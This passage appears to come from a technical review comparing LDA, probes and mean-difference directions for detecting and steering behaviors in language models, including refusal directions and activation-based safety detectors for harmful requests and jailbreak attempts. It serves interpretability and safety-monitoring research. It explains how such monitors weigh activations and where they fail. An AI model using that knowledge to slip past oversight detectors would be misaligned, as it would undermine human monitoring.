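Steering can show that the model's output depends on a direction, which detection cannot. But almost any steering vector changes the output if it is long enough, and two vectors of equal length can affect the model's output on unrelated text by very different amounts. A fair comparison of estimators therefore adjusts the steering strengths until the side effects are equal. Im and Li's comparison of PCA with the mean difference did not do this.

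Researchers can test estimators against a known answer by planting a direction in real activations. They take activations from texts without the behavior, add a known vector to half of them, and measure the cosine between that vector and each estimate. This measures estimation error under realistic noise, but it doesn't test whether a real behavior appears as one fixed shift or whether the model responds to that shift. Planting a random vector would also understate the advantage of LDA. LDA helps mainly by correcting for overlap between the planted vector and the few directions of largest variance, and a random vector would hardly overlap with them.

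Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, plant the cause of a direction instead of the direction itself. They train small transformers from scratch on sequences whose hidden source they control. In one experiment, every sequence consists of rolls of one biased die, and the model has to infer from the rolls which die it is. In their framework, the activation after a long sequence is approximately

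h ≈ μ + θ_z + ν_s,

where μ is the overall average, θ_z depends on the die and ν_s depends on the latest roll. They define θ_z as the average activation for that die minus the overall average, so it is a mean difference for more than two classes. When this sum holds, LDA and linear probes recover the same vectors as the averages. PCA does too, provided it compares only activations with the same latest roll. Otherwise ν_s would also add variance, and PCA would pick it up.

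This agreement depends on very clean data. Once the die and the latest roll are fixed, almost no noise remains for the estimators to handle differently. Some hidden causes don't produce such vectors. When Yan and colleagues hid a string of balanced brackets among random tokens, the activations no longer followed this structure, even though the researchers knew which string they had planted.

### Filters and patterns

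A filter is a set of weights that extracts a signal from data, and a pattern is the change that the signal makes in the data. Stefan Haufe and colleagues drew this distinction in 2014 to help interpret linear models of brain recordings. Sadeghi and Becker apply it to activations, where the LDA direction is a filter and the mean difference is a pattern.

Suppose a behavior raises the first of two coordinates by 2 and doesn't change the second, so δ = (2, 0). Both coordinates also vary with text length. Within each class, each coordinate has variance 4, and their covariance is 3. The LDA direction Σ_W⁻¹δ then points along (4, −3). Subtracting the second coordinate removes some of the variation due to length from the first, which raises the AUROC from 0.76 for the mean difference to 0.86. The second coordinate has a weight of −3 even though the behavior doesn't change it.

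Multiplying the filter by the covariance of all the activations recovers the pattern. With a share π of the texts showing the behavior, Σ_T = Σ_W + π(1 − π)δδᵀ, so

Σ_T w = (Σ_W + π(1 − π)δδᵀ)Σ_W⁻¹δ = (1 + π(1 − π)δᵀΣ_W⁻¹δ)δ.

The expression in parentheses on the right is a single number, so the result points along δ. In the example with equal classes, Σ_T has variances 5 and 4 and covariance 3, and multiplying it by (4, −3) gives (11, 0).

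The same multiplication works for any probe, because each entry of Σ_T w is the covariance between one coordinate and the probe's score. For LDA, it only returns the mean difference δ that the researcher started with, or an approximation of δ if the LDA direction includes a ridge term.

Adding the LDA filter to an activation lowers the second coordinate by 3 for every 4 it adds to the first, a combination that the behavior never produces. This gives a reason to expect the pattern to steer better, but doesn't prove that it will. Suppose the model's later layers respond to r·h, where r is the model's own filter for the behavior. If r is (1, 0), a push of size 1 has an effect of 1 along the pattern and 0.8 along the LDA filter. If the model also corrects for length, with r = (0.8, −0.6), the effect is 0.8 along the pattern and 1 along the LDA filter.

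### Steering at equal disturbance

According to Sadeghi and Becker, AxBench gave early evidence in January 2025 that a trained probe and the mean difference can detect equally well but differ when used for steering. Xenos and colleagues later used the benchmark for contrastive covariance steering. Such comparisons test two fixed directions at a chosen strength. They do not show whether a direction between them would work better, or whether one steers better because it disturbs the model more.

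Sadeghi and Becker tested the ridge family from LDA to the mean difference in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B. They used true and false answers to the 817 questions in TruthfulQA for truthfulness and 2,000 Yelp reviews for sentiment, and estimated the directions from about half of each data set. They expressed the ridge λ in units of τ, the average within-class variance per dimension, and tried 13 values from 0.001τ to 1,000τ as well as the mean difference. Because there were fewer texts than dimensions, the smallest values of λ give the data-piling direction instead of true LDA.

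To measure disturbance, they ran the model on 200 neutral sentences from Wikipedia and computed

K = average of KL(p₀ ‖ p_v),

where p₀ and p_v are the probabilities of the next token without and with steering. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, is zero when the two distributions are the same and grows as they differ. The researchers compared all directions at the value of K that the mean difference produced when its length was a tenth of the activation's, or a hundredth in Gemma.

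For a small push v, K is approximately vᵀGv, where the matrix G depends on the model and the neutral text. If the effect on the behavior is r·v, the direction with the largest effect at a fixed K is G⁻¹r. This has the same form as Σ_W⁻¹δ, but a researcher cannot compute r or G from the activations of contrast pairs, and so needs an experiment to find which estimate is closest to G⁻¹r.

For truthfulness, the steering effect was the change in the log-likelihood margin between the true answer and the likeliest false one. For sentiment, it was the change in the log-odds of positive over negative words after a review's opening words and the phrase "Overall, the experience was". The last two columns of the table show the effect of the best direction divided by that of the mean difference. The researchers chose the best direction on one set of held-out examples and measured its effect on another.

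| Concept and model | Best λ for detection | Best λ for steering | Relative effect, original texts | Relative effect, matched texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness, Llama | τ–3τ | 316τ | 1.01 | 1.04 |
| Truthfulness, Qwen | τ | 100τ–316τ | 1.10 | 1.08 |
| Truthfulness, Gemma | 0.3τ–τ | 32τ | 1.07 | 1.87 |
| Sentiment, Llama | 3τ | 32τ | 1.31 | 1.03 |
| Sentiment, Qwen | 3τ | 32τ | 1.56 | 1.31 |
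| Sentiment, Gemma | τ | 10τ–32τ | 1.27 | 0.99 |

The best probe was never the best steering direction. The best probes reached an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the mean difference, but the best steering directions were much closer to the mean difference. Using a probe weakened steering especially for truthfulness, where the direction at λ = τ had only 21 to 64% of the mean difference's effect.

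Steering had modest effects. Using the mean difference raised the truthfulness margin by between 0.33 and 0.60, which multiplies the likelihood of the true answer relative to the most likely false one by about 1.4 to 1.8. That may not change which answer the model gives.

#### Gains that depend on the texts

With the original texts, an intermediate direction steered sentiment 27 to 56% more strongly than the mean difference. For truthfulness, no intermediate direction achieved the 10% gain the researchers required, although one reached 9.6% in Qwen.

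In the original sentiment experiment, the probe used the first 120 words of a review, while the steering prompt contained only the first 24 words and the closing phrase. When Sadeghi and Becker used the steering prompt for both, the gain disappeared in Llama and Gemma and fell to 31% in Qwen. In all six cases, the best steering direction was still closer to the mean difference than the best probe was. The relative effect for truthfulness in Gemma is large mostly because the mean difference became weaker, with its effect falling from 0.56 to 0.19 after the researchers removed an instruction from the prompt.

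Correcting for covariance may therefore help when a researcher estimates a direction from one kind of text and steers on another. The mean difference is harder to improve on when both texts are of the same kind.

#### Ten layers in three models

The researchers repeated the original experiment at ten layers in every model, for both concepts. The best direction for steering was closer to the mean difference than the best direction for detection in 59 of the 60 combinations of model, layer and concept. The exception was truthfulness at an early layer of Llama, where the mean difference did not steer at all. In four of the 59 cases, the range of directions that the data could not distinguish from the best one for steering overlapped with the same range for detection. The 60 combinations amount to far fewer than 60 independent tests, since they involve only three models and two data sets.

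The best direction for steering can be closer to the mean difference than the best probe is without being the mean difference itself. With the original texts, an intermediate direction steered sentiment better than the mean difference at every layer where the mean difference steered. For truthfulness, an intermediate direction did better only at some layers, and at several of those the mean difference had little effect.

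A simple calculation explains most of the pattern. If only the part of the push along the mean difference δ affects the behavior, the effect is proportional to the strength of the push times its cosine with δ. Directions at the probe end had a cosine of 0.25 to 0.46 with δ, and at equal K the researchers could push them only 1.3 to 1.5 times as hard. The calculation correctly predicted where steering would peak in all six main cases. It underestimated the sentiment gains in Llama and Qwen, where part of the push perpendicular to δ must also have helped.

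Detection can be a poor predictor of steering. In Gemma, the mean difference had an AUROC of only 0.60 for truthfulness and 0.63 for sentiment, but it still steered both. According to Sadeghi and Becker, the mean difference contains a large component that helps with neither task. Sampling noise could partly explain this, because a few directions with very large variance can dominate the error in an average.

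#### Carrying directions to another model

Filters and patterns also transfer between models by different rules. Suppose a matrix M approximately converts activations of model A into those of model B, and N converts them back. A shift δ in A becomes Mδ in B. A filter w from A should score an activation h of B as it would score Nh in A. Since w·(Nh) = (Nᵀw)·h, the filter becomes Nᵀw in B.

Sadeghi and Becker fitted such maps on neutral text, without concept labels. The transferred probes kept 81 to 91% of the AUROC above chance that the target model's own probes achieved. Transferred mean differences kept 44 to 93% of the steering effect, a smaller share than the probes kept in 11 of 12 comparisons. AUROC has a ceiling that makes probes look easier to transfer. When the researchers measured separation in standard deviations instead, probes kept the larger share in only 9 of 12 comparisons.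 For steering, mean differences transferred with the rule for shifts worked better than those transferred with the rule for filters in all 12 comparisons.

#### Steering toward "I don't know"

Probing and steering results differed less for a third concept. Sadeghi and Becker asked the models 4,000 factual questions and estimated a direction by comparing questions a model got wrong in all six attempts with questions it answered correctly at least once. On questions where the model rarely repeated the same wrong answer, steering with the mean difference raised the share of "I don't know" replies by 44 percentage points in Llama, 30 in Qwen and 18 in Gemma. The increase was only 2 to 5 points on questions where the model consistently repeated the same wrong answer.

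At the same disturbance, the best probe did about as well as the mean difference in Qwen and Gemma. In Llama, the probe raised the share by 32 points, compared with 44 for the mean difference. The models already declined to answer most of the questions without a correct answer, so this direction may largely represent declining.

### Directions from the output weights

A contrast set may capture the condition that should trigger a behavior instead of the behavior itself. This may be why adding the mean difference that Galeone and colleagues computed increased fabrication. That mean difference tracks whether an entity is real, and it isn't necessarily the direction that makes the model refuse. Its cosine with their refusal direction was −0.06.

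They built that refusal direction without any contrast texts. Each row of a model's output matrix is the direction that raises the probability of one token. They averaged the rows for words that often begin a refusal, such as "No" and "cannot", and subtracted the average for words such as "Yes" and "The". The difference approximates r, the model's own filter, for the first word of the reply.

They also built a detection direction from the output matrix, using cautious openings such as "Unfortunately" and confident ones such as "Paris". Its cosine with the refusal direction was 0.12, and the range across four models was 0.12 to 0.20. They treat this small, stable cosine as a sign of the gap between detection and control. A simpler explanation is that the word lists overlap. Both directions add the row for "I" and subtract the row for "The", while "It" has opposite signs in the two. If the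 rows for different words were perpendicular and equally long, this overlap alone would give a cosine of 0.11.

The steering results are stronger evidence. Adding the detection direction from the output matrix reduced fabrication about invented entities from roughly 70% to 40%. When that direction was rotated 15° toward the refusal direction, the model refused 73% and 60% of the questions in two new sets of false questions and wrongly refused about 2% of real ones.

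For another behavior, wrapping JSON output in a code fence, the same direction worked for both detection and steering. The difference between the output rows for an opening brace and a code fence detected whether the model would use a fence, and adding this difference stopped the model from using one. A direction estimated from activations was nearly perpendicular to this one. Galeone and colleagues conclude that the cosine between a detection direction and a control direction does not predict whether a behavior can be steered.

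#### Six estimates of a refusal direction

Kazei estimated directions from the behavior itself, using 147 questions that Qwen3 1.7B refused and 402 that it answered incorrectly. The mean difference and the probe direction were 63° apart. All the refusals concerned events after the knowledge cutoff, while many of the wrong answers did not, so the mean difference also reflected how recent the topic was.

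Six candidate directions fell into two groups. The first contained the mean difference and several versions of the probe, which had cosines of 0.33 to 0.59 with each other. The second contained a sparse autoencoder feature that fires on refusals and a direction optimized to make the model begin with a refusal phrase. These two had a cosine of 0.64 with each other, but only 0.09 to 0.27 with the directions in the first group.

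The two directions in the second group needed smaller pushes to change the first word. The autoencoder feature changed it for all 30 test questions at about half the strength the probe needed. One version of the probe separated refusals from wrong answers as well as any other direction but had the weakest effect when used for steering.

Changing the first word often did not change whether the model refused. Pushing the activations along the probe direction by 0.9 times their typical length made 97% of the wrong answers start like refusals, but only 30% of the full replies were refusals. Forcing the model to start with the same words, without changing its activations, also produced refusals about a third of the time. A researcher who measured only the first word would therefore greatly overstate how well these directions control refusal.

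### LDA for steering reasoning

One set of experiments favors LDA for steering. In *Search for Truth from Reasoning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) steer models toward correct solutions to mathematics problems. They restart the model several times from the same sentence and label the sentence true if every attempt reaches the right answer and false if none does. They then sort the examples into clusters, compute an LDA direction for each cluster, and steer individual attention heads. When the model writes a sentence with high uncertainty, their method, DynaSteer, discards the sentence and generates a new one with steering.

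Replacing LDA with the mean difference lowered accuracy on all five benchmarks they tested in Qwen3 1.7B:

| Benchmark | No steering | Mean difference | LDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 79.6% | 81.5% | 82.9% |
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 69.2% | 72.6% | 74.8% |
| AMC23 (mathematics) | 40.0% | 42.5% | 47.5% |
| HumanEval+ (programming) | 65.2% | 65.9% | 67.7% |
| MBPP+ (programming) | 50.3% | 52.9% | 54.5% |

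Some of these gains amount to very few problems. The 5-point gain on AMC23 is two problems out of 40, and the 2.2-point gain on MATH500 is 11 out of 500.

In this method, LDA provides both the vector to add and the score that determines how strongly to steer. Activations that score further below the average for true sentences are steered more. Scoring is a detection task, so LDA should do better at it than the mean difference. With the mean difference, true sentences received 39% as much steering as false ones, and LDA reduced this unwanted steering. The formula also does not rescale the vectors, so replacing the mean difference with LDA may also change the steering strength.

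The experiment therefore shows that LDA improves the whole method, but not that its direction steers better at equal disturbance. Steering with the mean difference while using LDA only to set the strength would separate LDA's effect on strength from its effect on direction. Attention heads also have far fewer dimensions than the residual stream, which makes their covariance easier to estimate.

### Detection without unsafe examples

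All the estimators in these comparisons use labels. In *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026) measured how much worse detection gets without unsafe examples. Their unsupervised methods learn only from safe texts, about 206,000 per model, and flag activations that look unusual. They tested them on hateful language, requests for harmful content and attempts to bypass a model's safeguards.

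In the five models with at least 8 billion parameters, a supervised linear probe had an average AUROC of 0.972 to 0.993, depending on the model, while the best unsupervised method for each model had 0.904 to 0.942. The difference was much larger at a practical threshold. When the detectors wrongly flagged 5% of safe texts, the probe caught roughly 90 to 96% of unsafe ones, and the unsupervised method with the highest rate caught 46 to 73%.

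Mahalanobis distance, one of the unsupervised methods, measures how far a new activation is from the average safe activation. It uses the covariance of the safe activations to give more weight to distance along low-variance directions. LDA applies a similar weighting, but it also uses δ to determine which differences matter. More safe texts would improve the covariance estimate without providing δ, so an unusual but harmless text could still receive a high score.

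A few labels close most of the gap between unsupervised methods and a supervised probe. Chen and colleagues made the test harder by adding harmless texts from sources absent from training. One of their unsupervised methods then had an AUROC of 0.27 to 0.75, compared with 0.95 to 0.98 for the supervised probe. The method reached 0.96 to 0.99 after they used 1% of the unsafe texts and 1% of the new harmless ones to adjust the scores within each cluster of activations. The adjusted method is no longer unsupervised, but the result suggests that a small set of labeled examples is worth collecting.

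### Useful directions that are not exclusive to safety

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) question in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct* whether safety has its own linear subspace. Most of their evidence concerns a model's weights. They identified the main directions in which safety training had changed the weights, then trained the model further and kept only the part of the new weight changes along those directions. This preserved more of the effect of both useful and harmful training data than keeping an equally large part along random directions. When they removed those directions from the weight changes produced by training on a mixture of useful and harmful data, performance on mathematics and harmful behavior decreased together.

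They also compared activations for mathematics problems with those for two sets of harmful prompts, using 5,000 prompts from each source. For each source, they found the subspace that contains a chosen share of the activations' total squared length. The subspaces for the two harmful sets sometimes overlapped less with each other than with the subspace for mathematics. They conclude that "safety alignment is not linearly separable in LLMs".

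The activation experiment doesn't support such a strong conclusion. Two classes can have the same high-variance subspace even when a probe separates them perfectly. Suppose harmful and harmless activations both have variance 100 along one axis and 1 along another, and their averages are 3 and −3 on the second axis. The first axis contains 91% of the total squared length in both sets, so the subspace that keeps 90% of it is the same for both. A probe along the second axis would still have an AUROC above 0.9999.

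The supervised probe that Chen and colleagues trained is direct evidence of linear separation between safe and unsafe texts. Their unsafe texts included examples from BeaverTails and ToxiGen, which Ponkshe and colleagues used as their two sources of harmful prompts. Some of the separation could come from style differences between data sets, although the safe texts included the safe portions of the evaluation benchmarks.

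A direction can also be useful even if it isn't specific to one behavior. A probe for harmful requests may catch most of them but also give high scores to some violent fiction, and a researcher can measure those false alarms. A steering direction that changes both refusal and tone may be acceptable if the change in tone is small.

The objection is stronger against methods that need the directions to serve only the target behavior, such as deleting a "safety subspace" or protecting it during further training. If the same directions support useful abilities, deleting them will damage those abilities, however accurate the estimate. The damage may appear only on tasks such as mathematics, so the researcher has to test those tasks too, even if K is low on neutral sentences.
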